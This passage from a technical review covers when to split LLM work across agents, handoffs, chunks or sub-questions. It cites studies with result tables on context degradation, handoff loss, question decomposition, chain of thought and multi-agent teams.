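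Tran and Kiela tested the argument on two sets of multi-hop questions, FRAMES and the MuSiQue questions that require four facts. They ran Qwen3-30B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the average accuracy over the eight combinations of model and question set, with equal limits on thinking tokens.

| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Workers in sequence | Workers in parallel |
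|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 38.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 39.6% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% |

The split systems won only at 100 tokens, too few for any system to reason usefully. From 500 tokens on, the single agent had the highest average of the three. Its lead varied by model. On MuSiQue with 1,000 tokens, the DeepSeek model scored 40.7% alone and 32.0% with workers in sequence, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41.3% and 40.0%.

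Splitting also changed which questions the system got right. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 tokens, the single agent correctly answered 124 MuSiQue questions that the sequential workers missed, and the workers correctly answered 72 that the single agent missed. The workers considered about twice as many people, places and other candidates, which sometimes turned up an answer the single agent missed. But they also drifted from the question. In 23 of the 124 cases, the correct answer appeared in their reasoning but not in their final answer.

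Tran and Kiela then deliberately damaged the context, using Qwen3-30B and MuSiQue. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent was still ahead. At 70%, the sequential workers were clearly better. Masking tokens had a similar effect, but when tokens were deleted, the single agent kept a small lead even with 70% gone. It also stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences on the same topic. Splitting the work seems to have helped when much of the text was corrupt, but not when it was incomplete or padded. Few real contexts are 70% random words, though, and the test doesn't show how long an intact context has to be before it causes as much trouble. The main experiment comes close to the argument's ideal conditions, because a few thousand tokens of reasoning put little strain on a model's context.

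### Weighing the two losses

In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) put both losses into one formula. They measure each in *log-loss*, which is −ln(p) for a step that succeeds with probability p. A step that succeeds 95% of the time has a log-loss of 0.051. If steps fail independently, their success probabilities multiply, so their log-losses add and the whole task succeeds with probability e^(−total log-loss).

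Their example is an agent that checks a ledger, one transaction per step. They chose the following figures to be plausible and did not measure them:

- The task description is 1,000 tokens long, and each transaction adds 400.
- A summary for the next agent is 300 tokens long.
- Each step has a log-loss of 0.002 + 0.000005 × the length of the context in tokens.
- Each handoff adds a log-loss of 0.02.

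At step t, an agent working alone has 1,000 + 400t tokens in its context, so the step has a log-loss of 0.007 + 0.002t. Over 20 steps this adds up to 0.56, so the agent succeeds with probability e^(−0.56), or 57%.

Suppose each agent does a single step. The first has a log-loss of 0.009. Each of the other 19 has 1,700 tokens in its context, for a log-loss of 0.0105, plus 0.02 for the handoff. The total is 0.009 + 19 × 0.0305 = 0.5885, which gives a 56% chance of success. The fresh contexts make each step more reliable, but the losses from the handoffs cancel that gain.

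Agents that do five steps each need only three handoffs. The first agent's steps have a total log-loss of 0.065. Each later agent also has the summary in its context, which brings its steps to 0.0725, and the handoff brings that to 0.0925. The total is 0.065 + 3 × 0.0925 = 0.3425, for a success rate of 71%. The same sums for other lengths give this table:

| Steps per agent | Success on 20 steps | Success on 100 steps |
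|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 5% |
| 2 | 67% | 12% |
| 5 | 71% | 16% |
| 10 | 67% | 12% |
| All | 57% | 0.002% |

An agent working alone on 100 steps would succeed about once in 50,000 attempts. Agents that each do one step also do poorly, because their 99 handoffs alone would reduce the success rate to 14%, even if they never made a mistake on a transaction.

For a long task, the best number of steps per agent is about

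√(2h / (λk)),

where h is the log-loss of a handoff, λ the increase in a step's log-loss per token of context, and k the number of tokens each step adds. Here that is √(0.04 / 0.002), or about 4.5. Subtasks should be longer when handoffs lose more, and shorter when accuracy falls quickly with context. If λ is zero, the context does no harm and splitting never helps, which is Tran and Kiela's conclusion. MAKER is at the other extreme: each call received the complete position of the discs, so a handoff lost almost nothing.

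### A test with real ledgers

Anchan and Sen then ran a similar task on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. The ledgers contained deposits, withdrawals, percentage fees and temporary holds. Some entries released a hold or reversed a transaction from three to twelve steps earlier. These entries identified the earlier step only by number, so the agent had to find the amount in its context or in a note. In the split version, each agent handled five transactions and then wrote a note of up to about 300 tokens with the balance, the open holds and the last twelve transactions.

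They first measured the two losses. The single agent's error rate per step rose from 2.7% with fewer than 2,000 tokens in its context to 71% with more than 36,000. To measure the handoff loss, they had the model process twelve transactions and then do the next five twice, once in the same context and once from a note. It made fewer errors from the note (2.0% against 5.2%) because its context was shorter. After correcting for length, they estimated the log-loss of a handoff at 0.036, but the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 0.18. From these measurements, they calculated that five-step agents should start to do better at 10 transactions, with a range of 6 to 27.

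The next table compares their predictions with the results on 100 ledgers of each length. A ledger counts as a success if every change to the balance was right and every note carried the balance forward correctly. Percentage fees don't count, because one wrong balance makes every later fee wrong.

| Transactions | One agent, predicted | One agent, observed | Five-step agents, predicted | Five-step agents, observed |
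|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

Splitting the work gave better results at every length, including when only the final balance counted (64% against 49%, 18% against 4%, and 10% against 0%). The predictions for the five-step agents are a stronger test than those for the single agent, which used error rates from the same runs. The researchers also settled the details of their analysis only after all the runs were complete.

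All three lengths are above the predicted crossover of 10 transactions, so the experiment doesn't show that a single agent does better on short ledgers. The token budgets matched only for the steps themselves. With notes included, the split version generated twice as many tokens as the single agent at 20 transactions but about the same number at 100, where the single agent had to read ten times as much text. The experiment tested only one model on one task, and the note suited that task unusually well because it listed the last twelve transactions and no entry referred back further.

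A pilot study with the same model shows how much the effect of a long context depends on the task. Anchan and Sen put up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant prose before short arithmetic problems. The share of wrong numbers rose only from 5.5% without the prose to 6.0% with the most. But the share of responses that left out the required separate answer line rose from zero to 25.5%. The added prose would hardly affect a person reading the answers, but a program that looks for the answer line could not use a quarter of the responses.

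### Handing over unfinished work

The ledger agents had instructions about exactly what to write down, but on a more open task, an agent has to decide what the next one will need. *RECAP* (2026) gives a typical instruction, which is to summarize the progress and decisions so far, important constraints, the remaining steps and any critical data. The next context contains only the original task, this summary, and the latest action with its result.

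The timing of the summary matters too. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent summarising at fixed intervals will often do so in the middle of a subgoal and discard information it still needs. If it waits until the context is nearly full, it works for a long time with outdated text and old errors in its context.

In programming, a successor can often recover lost information from the files, but this takes work. *Handoff Debt* (2026) studied coding agents that took over interrupted tasks. Agents that received only the files started with a short context, but they repeated tests and had to work out what their predecessor had intended. With the full record, agents started with a much longer context but often explored less and used fewer tokens in total. Notes are a middle option, though they can mislead if they leave out evidence or if the successor trusts them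 too much.

Work that the first agent has only partly understood is harder to hand over. For *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) built 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. In one of them, the agent has to set two dials to match the display on two lamps and then press buttons in the right order, with no on-screen instructions to do so. Liu's reference model reached the goal in 0.6% of attempts without help and in 95.8% when given the rules in at most 300 characters. A short note can therefore convey the rules if its writer knows them.

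Liu had a single agent play eight rounds and keep the full record, then compared it to a chain of eight agents that played one round each and passed on a 300-character note. All six models learned less in the chain. After eight rounds, the chain had learned about as much as the single agent had after four.

Two variations show where the loss came from. When each new agent received the complete record, the loss disappeared, so changing agents did not cause it. When the notes stayed at 300 characters but each writer could consult the complete record, the chain recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the worlds with the largest losses. The main problem was therefore that writers were summarising a summary. Some rules can be found only by comparing several rounds, which a writer who has seen one round and an old note can't do. GPT-6.1 Sol's notes contained 47% of the facts about a world when it could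 consult the complete record, compared with 24% in the ordinary chain.

Instructions to record evidence, revise the old note, or list what was confirmed and what was still open made little difference, but longer notes helped. There was no loss in worlds that a model could figure out within two rounds, or in those it never figured out, so a stronger model would still lose information, but on harder problems. A developer can reduce the loss by storing the full record and writing every new summary from it. Handing work over after a subtask has produced a definite result, such as a proven lemma or a program that passes its tests, should also help.

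### Cutting up a long text

The same trade-off arises when a system divides a long document among parallel agents. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, cut texts of 128,000 tokens into chunks, gave each chunk to a worker, and had a manager combine the results. They distinguish three kinds of loss. *Task noise* arises when passages in different chunks make sense only together. *Model noise* is the workers' errors, which increase with the length of the chunk. *Aggregator noise* is the manager's errors in combining the results. Each kind of loss leaves a fraction of the best possible score, and the fractions multiply. If they are 95%, 80% and 90%, the system achieves 68% of that score.

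Suppose the task is to find the second-smallest number in a list, and one chunk contains 1, 8 and 9 while another contains 2, 6 and 7. If each worker reports the second-smallest number in its chunk, the manager receives 8 and 6 but not the correct answer, 2. Each worker has to report its two smallest numbers instead. Xu and colleagues had a planning model rewrite the workers' instructions in this way, which gave better results than passing the original question to every worker.

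The table shows Llama 3.1 70B's results on four tasks. The figures are accuracies, except for question answering, where they measure overlap with a reference answer.

| Task | Whole text | 1,000-token chunks | 16,000-token chunks | 64,000-token chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a value in a list | 15% | 99% | 100% | 91% |
| Find the kth largest or smallest number | 9% | 47% | 57% | 39% |
| Answer questions about a text | 56% | 44% | 63% | 41% |
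| Identify a speaker whose name is hidden | 18% | 4% | 7% | 17% |

Splitting the text helped a lot with looking up values and finding numbers, because a worker can process one chunk without knowing what is in the others. In question answering, only medium-sized chunks did better than the whole text. Small chunks worked badly for the speaker task because the clues are spread over conversations throughout a script. Overlapping neighbouring chunks by 1,000 tokens didn't improve the results on that task.

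On tasks that split well, a weaker model given short chunks can beat a stronger one given the whole text. In a test of finding numbers in a list, GPT-4o mini scored 55% with chunks of 4,000 tokens, while GPT-4o scored 33% with the whole list. Both models date from 2024, and newer models that use long texts better probably benefit from splitting only when the text is longer. But even a better model can't connect two passages if it receives only one of them.

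Developers can find a good chunk size by testing each size on a few documents. Xu and colleagues compared sizes chosen this way with the best size from a full search. With five documents per size, the choice was the best one or close to it in all six cases they report. With three, it was sometimes much worse. For Llama on question answering, the three-document test led to chunks of 2,000 tokens, which scored 55%, while chunks of 16,000 scored 63%.

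## Splitting a question into sub-questions

Answering a short question may take several steps, even though the question can't be cut into chunks like a long document. To find the birth year of the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*, for example, a model has to identify the author, John Boyne, and then recall that he was born in 1971. A user can leave the model to work this out, ask it to write down its reasoning, or split the question into sub-questions.

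### The first prompts for splitting questions

In 2022, chain-of-thought prompting worked well on problems similar to the examples in the prompt, but often failed on harder ones. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) proposed a two-stage method. The model first splits the problem into easier sub-problems, using a few examples of how to do so. It then solves them in order, and each answer is added to the context for the next.

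Their most striking result was on SCAN, a test in which a model translates commands into sequences of actions. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) illustrates the method with the command "look around right thrice and walk twice". "Look right" means turning right and looking, "around" means doing this four times, and "thrice" means doing all of that three times. With the two walks at the end, the answer has 26 actions. The model splits the command into "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice", so each translation adds only a little to an earlier one.

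On the version of SCAN with the longest answers, OpenAI's code-davinci-002, a model from the GPT-3 family, scored 99.7% with least-to-most prompting and 16.2% with chain of thought. Both prompts contained the same 14 example translations. Least-to-most prompting added eight examples of how to split a command into parts, and the model then solved the parts one after another.

The gain was much smaller on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where accuracy rose from 60.9% to 62.4%. Accuracy rose from 39.1% to 45.2% on problems that needed at least five steps, but fell slightly on those that needed two. A model can learn to split SCAN commands from a few examples because they follow about 20 grammar rules, whereas splitting a mathematics problem requires understanding it. Zhou and colleagues found that the model could solve almost every problem it had missed when they split the problem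 by hand, but they point out that someone who can split a problem correctly has essentially solved it. The example splits also didn't work for other kinds of question, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop.

*Decomposed Prompting* (2022) gives each type of subtask its own prompt with its own examples. For example, to join the first letters of the words in "Jack Ryan", one prompt splits the name into words, another extracts the letters and a third joins them. A developer can write and reuse these prompts without examples of the full task.

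The table applies the methods to one question. A café sells 3 trays of 12 buns in the morning and 9 more buns in the afternoon. How many buns does it sell that day? Real prompts would usually also include worked examples.

| Method | Instruction or sub-question | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Give only the final answer. | 45 |
| Chain of thought | Think step by step. | 3 × 12 = 36, and 36 + 9 = 45. |
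| Least-to-most, call 1 | Which simpler question comes first? | How many buns does it sell in the morning? |
| Least-to-most, call 2 | How many buns does it sell in the morning? | 3 × 12 = 36 |
| Least-to-most, call 3 | The original question, with the morning's answer | 36 + 9 = 45 |
| Decomposed prompting, planner | Which operations does this need, in order? | Multiply, then add. |
| Decomposed prompting, multiplier | How many buns are on 3 trays of 12? | 36 |
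| Decomposed prompting, adder | What is 36 plus 9? | 45 |

### Both parts right, the whole wrong

In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on two-step questions about celebrities and other encyclopaedic topics. The models often answered both steps correctly when asked them separately, but got the combined question wrong. Press and colleagues called this the *compositionality gap*.

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the gap in newer models. Their four main tasks included finding an author's birth year from a book title and translating the opposite of a word into Spanish. They calculated how often a model got the whole task wrong when it got every step right. The gap was 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, and 39% for the largest, with 405 billion. It didn't shrink between the 70-billion-parameter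 model and the largest one. Reasoning helped more in one pair of models from the same generation, with a gap of 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for the reasoning model o4-mini.

A model doesn't always need to work out the middle step internally to answer the whole question correctly. Khandelwal and Pavlick decoded the intermediate activity of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model into words. When the model correctly gave the Spanish for a word's opposite, the English opposite usually appeared partway through the network. When it correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, they detected no sign of the director's name. The method can miss information that a network stores in another form, but the model may have linked the film directly to the year. If so, making it name the director first replaces one learned link with two that it may have learned less well.

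### Why intermediate steps can help

Once a model has written "John Boyne", it only has to answer a simple question about one person. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* that intermediate steps can also make a task easier to learn.

A standard example is a puzzle about strings of 40 random bits (ones and zeros). A hidden rule picks 20 positions, and the task is to determine whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even. Suppose a learner sees only strings and final answers. A guess with 19 of the 20 positions right agrees with the correct answers only half the time, which is no better than chance, so the learner can't tell that it is close. There are about 138 billion ways to choose the positions. A neural network learns through many small adjustments, and here almost no adjustment brings a measurable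 improvement. (A program that treats the examples as equations can solve the puzzle quickly.)

If each training example also gives the running result after every chosen bit, the learner can find the first position by comparing 40 candidates, then the second, and so on, in at most 20 × 40 = 800 comparisons. Wies, Levine and Shashua proved that intermediate results can make a task learnable even when a network can't learn it from final answers alone, provided the task splits into a manageable number of simple steps that each depend on only a few earlier results.

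The theorem is about training, not prompting. Steps in a prompt help only if the model can already carry them out. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, studied this condition for tasks that a model has never seen as a whole but that consist of operations it knows. With N worked examples in the prompt, the error on the whole task is at most the sum over all steps *k* of

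β*k* × e^(−α*k*N) + ε*k*.

Here α*k* measures how quickly the examples reveal which operation step *k* requires, and β*k* covers difficulties that don't depend on the number of examples. The last term, ε*k*, measures how far the real model falls short of an ideal learner. Extra examples shrink the first part but don't necessarily shrink ε*k*, so a single operation that the model performs badly can ruin the result.

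Tong and colleagues tested this with a small Llama 3.2 model that could already add numbers of up to five digits. They trained it on six-digit addition and then gave it seven-digit sums, such as 1,234,561 + 1,323,212. One plan splits off the last digits:

- 123,456 + 132,321 = 255,777, and ten times that is 2,557,770.
- 1 + 2 = 3.
- 2,557,770 + 3 = 2,557,773.

The model had 10,000 training examples for each operation this plan requires. The other plan splits off the first digits:

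- 1,000,000 + 1,000,000 = 2,000,000.
- 234,561 + 323,212 = 557,773.
- 2,000,000 + 557,773 = 2,557,773.

The second plan looks just as easy to a person, but it includes seven-digit additions that the model had not learned. Compared with answering directly, the model did much better with the first plan and worse with the second, where each step was less reliable than the one before.

A plan with unfamiliar operations isn't always worse than no plan. In another experiment, small networks learned three operations, x + 1, 2x and x − 3, keeping only the remainder after dividing each result by 17. They then had to calculate 2x − 1, which never appeared as a task in training. With 64 examples in the prompt, they were wrong 96.5% of the time when they answered directly, about as often as if they had guessed. When they applied the three familiar operations in order, they were wrong 0.8% of the time.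 With a plan of the same length that began with two unfamiliar operations, x + 2 and 2x − 2, they were still wrong 89.8% of the time. Most of the benefit therefore came from using familiar operations rather than from writing intermediate results.

### Gains that disappear in stronger models

In these experiments, the researchers knew which operations the models had learned. It is much harder to tell whether a model knows the answer to each part of a factual question. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,433 multi-hop questions from six datasets. The models had to answer from memory, without searching the web. A language model drafted sub-questions for every question, and the researchers checked them by hand so that bad ones wouldn't affect the comparison.

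One question was which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. Its sub-questions ask for the founding members, their capitals and the northernmost of those. Madhwal and colleagues compared three ways of asking:

- *Direct*: the model received only the original question and gave one answer.
- *Whole plan*: the model received all the sub-questions and answered them in one response.
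- *Separate calls*: the model received one sub-question at a time, with earlier answers filled in.

The table gives average accuracy over the six datasets, with each dataset counting equally, and the change in percentage points from the direct answer.

| Model | Direct | Whole plan | Separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 21.8% | +10.1 | +5.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 16.9% | +9.9 | +7.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.9% | +10.7 | +14.1 |
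| Qwen3 32B | 24.3% | +11.9 | +9.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.1% | +11.0 | +12.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.2% | +11.5 | +11.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.9% | −3.0 | −3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | +0.6 | −3.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.6% | +0.3 | −3.7 |

Splitting questions helped all six smaller models on average but helped the other three, which were frontier models at the time, very little. On Bamboogle, a set of 123 questions, Llama 3.3 70B gained 26.8 points from the whole plan, while GPT-5.1 gained 3.2. On MuSiQue, GPT-5.1 fell from 53.9% to 46.1% with separate calls. The smaller models' gains also varied by dataset, and none gained more than 4.6 points on HotpotQA.

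Some of the smaller models' gains may have come from other differences between the prompts. The whole-plan prompts included a few worked examples, while the direct prompts had none. The direct prompt also told the models to write only the final answer, so a model that didn't reason before answering couldn't write out the steps. GPT-5.1 and the Gemini models are reasoning models, which may already split a question themselves. Tran and Kiela's tests with equal budgets also suggest that such models gain little from an imposed split.

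Another disadvantage of separate calls was that the model didn't see the original question until the final prompt, which combined the answers. Until then, it couldn't tell whether an answer fit what the user wanted to know. This may explain why separate calls did worse than the whole plan for all three frontier models.

A correct split can help or harm. Madhwal and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro how many more home runs one baseball player had hit than another, identifying each only by an achievement. Without the plan, the model answered 142. With the plan, it identified the players as Willie Mays and Jackie Robinson, recalled their totals of 660 and 141, and correctly answered 519. Asked to name the tallest building in the state that contains Yosemite National Park, the model was right without the plan, but with it, the model identified California and then chose the wrong building. It may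 have known a shortcut to this second answer, much like Llama's direct link from a film to a year.

### Using disagreement to find errors

Splitting a question can still be useful when it doesn't make a model more accurate. A model that knows the facts should reach the same final answer whether it answers directly or through sub-questions, but if it is guessing, the two answers are more likely to differ. Madhwal and colleagues therefore had models answer both ways and replaced the direct answer with "I don't know" whenever the two disagreed.

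On Bamboogle, this method rejected 14 of GPT-5.1's direct answers, and 12 of those (86%) were wrong. GPT-5.1 gave 19 wrong direct answers in total, so the method caught 63% of them. Asking GPT-5.1 whether it was sure caught only 37%.

When a model's direct answer differs from its split (whole-plan) answer, the disagreement doesn't show which is right. In such cases with GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the split answer was correct about 16% of the time and the direct answer about 17%, so switching to the split answer would not have helped. Both answers were wrong about 67% of the time, and a better way of asking can't supply a fact the model doesn't know.

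The method also misses errors that a model makes consistently. On CRAG, GPT-5.1 often gave the same wrong answer whether it answered directly or split the question, and comparing the two answers caught only 40% of its errors. Asking the model whether it was sure worked better there, and combining the two checks worked better still. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, sampling seven answers to the same question and checking how many agreed worked slightly better than comparing answers with and without splitting.

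The check used 5.6 times as many tokens as a direct answer, and it depends on splitting the question well. Qwen2.5 72B wrote the splits, and 103 of the 120 that the researchers inspected were valid.

### Where step-by-step reasoning helps

A chain of thought is a milder form of splitting because the model chooses the steps and keeps the question in its context throughout. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague et al., 2025) reviewed more than 100 papers and tested 14 models on 20 datasets. Chain-of-thought prompting helped mainly with mathematics and logic. On MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, it made almost no difference unless the question or the answer contained an equals sign. This fits the examples above, since a calculation has definite intermediate results to write down and a question about a single fact does not.

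Most of those tests used models without built-in reasoning. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke and colleagues, 2025) found that explicitly asking reasoning models to think step by step made them slower and improved their accuracy little or not at all. For other models, it raised average accuracy slightly but sometimes led to errors on questions they would otherwise have got right.

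Reasoning in words makes models do worse on some tasks. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2025) tested models on tasks that people do worse at when they have to put their thinking into words, such as recognising faces and learning patterns from examples without being told the rule. When models had to judge whether strings of letters followed a hidden grammar, the reasoning model o1-preview scored 36.3 percentage points lower than GPT-4o did without a chain of thought. But models showed no such loss on some other tasks that verbal thinking makes harder for people, so human performance is only a rough guide to where reasoning in words will hurt models.

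### Choosing when to split

Splitting helps with some questions and wastes tokens on others, so a system could decide case by case whether to split. *Select-Then-Decompose* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o mini choose from six methods, ranging from a direct answer to a plan with a separate call for each subtask. The model then rates its confidence in the resulting answer from 0 to 1. If the rating is below 0.7, the system tries another method, up to a limit.

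The table shows scores out of 100, with the average number of tokens per problem in brackets.

| Task | Chain of thought, one call | Best method with several calls | Select-Then-Decompose |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 93.2 (396) | 92.3 (2,443) | 93.6 (517) |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 50.7 (890) | 52.1 (10,521) | 52.4 (2,560) |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 86.3 (725) | 90.1 (3,422) | 88.6 (846) |
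| Questions about supplied texts (HotpotQA) | 63.0 (1,467) | 65.5 (6,600) | 65.3 (1,640) |
| Story with 5 trivia answers | 49.8 (591) | 64.6 (3,432) | 59.2 (2,903) |
| Story with 10 trivia answers | 51.2 (816) | 64.1 (6,596) | 55.7 (1,462) |

On HotpotQA, the system came close to the best method with about a quarter of the tokens, mostly by not splitting questions. Across the benchmarks, about 85% of its final answers came from methods that use a single call. Splitting into several calls made little difference in mathematics but helped a lot with the stories, which had to include the answers to several unrelated trivia questions. These tasks suit a parallel split because a model can look up each answer independently. For stories with ten answers, a plan with parallel branches scored 64.1, while a plan with one long sequence scored 54.2 and used almost three times as many tokens.

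The system did worst on the stories with ten answers, where splitting was most useful. It averaged only 1.57 calls on them, probably because GPT-4o mini gave high confidence ratings to stories that contained wrong answers. A confidence rating from the same model is a much weaker check than Lean's check of a proof.

Liu, Liu and colleagues also found that, on MATH, using a larger model to carry out the plan improved accuracy more than using a larger model to write it. In Hilbert's results on PutnamBench, by contrast, a weak planner cancelled out most of the benefit of splitting. A rough plan may be good enough for a problem with a few familiar steps, but not for a proof in which each lemma has to be true, useful and exactly stated.

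### Choosing where to split

A system also has to decide which parts belong together. Suppose Alice needs to meet Bob and Charlie separately. The two bookings look independent, but both use Alice's time. Bob is free only in the afternoon, while Alice and Charlie are free in the morning and afternoon. If the system books Charlie in one subtask without considering Bob, it may choose the afternoon and leave no time for Bob.

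Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach for Systematic Decomposition of Complex LLM Tasks*, use such dependencies to choose the split. Their system, ACONIC, represents a task as variables and constraints and links any two variables that share a constraint. It then sorts the variables into overlapping groups that form a tree. All the variables in a constraint must appear together in at least one group, and all the groups that contain a given variable must be connected in the tree. If the solutions for the groups agree on the variables they share, they combine into a solution for the whole task.

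The best grouping makes the largest group as small as possible. The size of that group minus one is the *treewidth*, which measures how tightly the problem is connected. If A constrains B, B constrains C and C constrains D, the groups are AB, BC and CD, and the treewidth is 1. If each of the four variables constrains every other, they all have to go in one group, so the treewidth is 3 and the problem has no useful split.

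Zhou, Xu and colleagues tested ACONIC on SAT-Bench, a set of logic puzzles written as stories. A model assigns true or false to each variable over several rounds. With chain of thought, the model received all the conditions in every round, while with ACONIC it received only the conditions for the group that contained a violated one. ACONIC raised the share of solved puzzles from 49.3% to 58.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 21.5% to 36.5% for Llama 3 70B. Tree of thoughts nearly matched ACONIC on Llama, with 34.8%.

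ACONIC used far fewer tokens than tree of thoughts, though. On a smaller sample chosen to cover easy and hard puzzles, it used about 19,000 tokens per puzzle, compared with 210,000 for tree of thoughts and 24,000 for chain of thought. A generic divide-and-conquer method used 129,000 and solved no more puzzles than chain of thought. ACONIC solved 29.3% of this sample and tree of thoughts 26.8%. These scores would be consistent with a sample of 41 puzzles, and the difference would then be a single puzzle.

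The system also helped models write database queries. The researchers gave the model a few connected tables at a time instead of the whole database structure, and accuracy on the Spider benchmark was 56.1%, compared with 50.7% for tree of thoughts.

ACONIC needs an exact description of the constraints before it can split a problem. SAT-Bench supplies a logical formula with each story, and a database lists the links between its tables. Zhou, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary constraint solver could solve the SAT-Bench puzzles directly from those formulas, and that a simple path-finding algorithm could find how to connect the tables. In most everyday tasks, some constraints are vague or unstated, so a model would first have to identify them. If it missed any, it could put parts that depend on each other into separate subtasks.

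## One agent or several on the same task

Agents that search the web, edit files or run programs can divide their work too, but they often don't know in advance which parts depend on each other. What an agent finds in one file may determine which file it needs next, so even a sensible initial split can separate dependent steps. Researchers have tested the effect of dividing work by giving the same tasks to single agents and to teams.

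### Teams on six kinds of task

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- In an *independent* team, the agents work without contact, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.
- In a *centralised* team, a coordinator assigns the work and checks the results.
- In a *decentralised* team, the agents discuss the task with each other until they agree.
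- A *hybrid* team has a coordinator, but the agents can also exchange some messages directly.

They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four sets of tasks and eight of them on two more, for a total of 260 combinations of model, system and task set. All systems had the same tools and the same maximum number of reasoning rounds. A team's members shared these rounds, so each member had fewer than a single agent working alone.

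The table gives the single agents' average success rate and the relative change for two kinds of team.

| Tasks | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office work (WorkBench) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
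| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

Decentralised teams did best on web research (+9.2%) and office work (+5.6%). The average change across all teams and tasks was −0.3%, because the large gains and losses almost cancelled out. The small differences in software repair and command-line work could be due to chance, because each combination was tested on only 20 tasks.

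The run records suggest why finance and crafting differ so much. In a financial analysis, one agent can read the news about a merger while another reads the company's filings and a third considers the effect on its operations. A single agent must do these in turn and often covers each source only briefly. In the crafting game, a single agent can make a stone wall in three steps: look up the recipe, move the stone to the crafting grid and craft the wall. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The first two jobs didn't need separate agents, and the messages between the agents used up rounds.

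Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all 260 results. It predicts that extra agents start to reduce performance once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. A strong single agent leaves less room for improvement, while coordination takes just as much effort. The 45% figure is imprecise because it comes from dividing one estimated effect by another, and the first, the direct effect of adding agents, was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Two results also don't fit the prediction. Decentralised teams helped with office work, even though single agents already succeeded 62.9% of the time, and centralised teams did worse at the command line, even though single agents succeeded only 34.4% of the time.

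The statistical model explained a little over a third of the variation in success rates among combinations left out of the fitting (R² = 0.373). A much simpler version with only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination explained little more. The full version identified the best system in 87% of the cases left out, compared with 54% for a version based on ability alone. But those cases came from the same six sets of tasks used to fit the model, so the test doesn't show how well it would do on other kinds of tasks.

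Kim and colleagues also estimated that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times, since a centralised team's coordinator can catch a mistake before it reaches the final answer. These figures, estimated from the text of the runs, describe the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the number of failed tasks. On average, single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks and independent teams on 63.0%, which is only 1.18 times as many. Error amplification also didn't help predict success once the statistical model took the other measures into account.

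### Bridge edges

To split a task, a developer needs to know where to cut it. *When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) represents a finished run as a graph of its steps. An arrow leads from one step to a later one if the later step would go noticeably worse without the earlier one in the agent's context. A *bridge edge* is an arrow whose removal would split the graph into separate pieces.

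Suppose an agent has to order a meal for a group of colleagues:

1. List the restaurants near the office.
2. Read reviews of the restaurants (uses step 1).
3. Choose a restaurant (uses steps 1 and 2).
4. Get its menu (uses step 3).
5. Mark the dishes that fit everyone's diet (uses step 4).
6. Order the food (uses steps 4 and 5).

The arrow from step 3 to step 4 is the only bridge, meaning the only arrow whose removal would split the six steps into two unconnected groups. One agent can therefore do the first three steps and give a second agent only the name of the restaurant. But if the order should also include dishes that reviewers praised, step 6 depends on step 2 as well. The graph then has no bridge, and if the second agent received only the name, it would have to read the reviews again.

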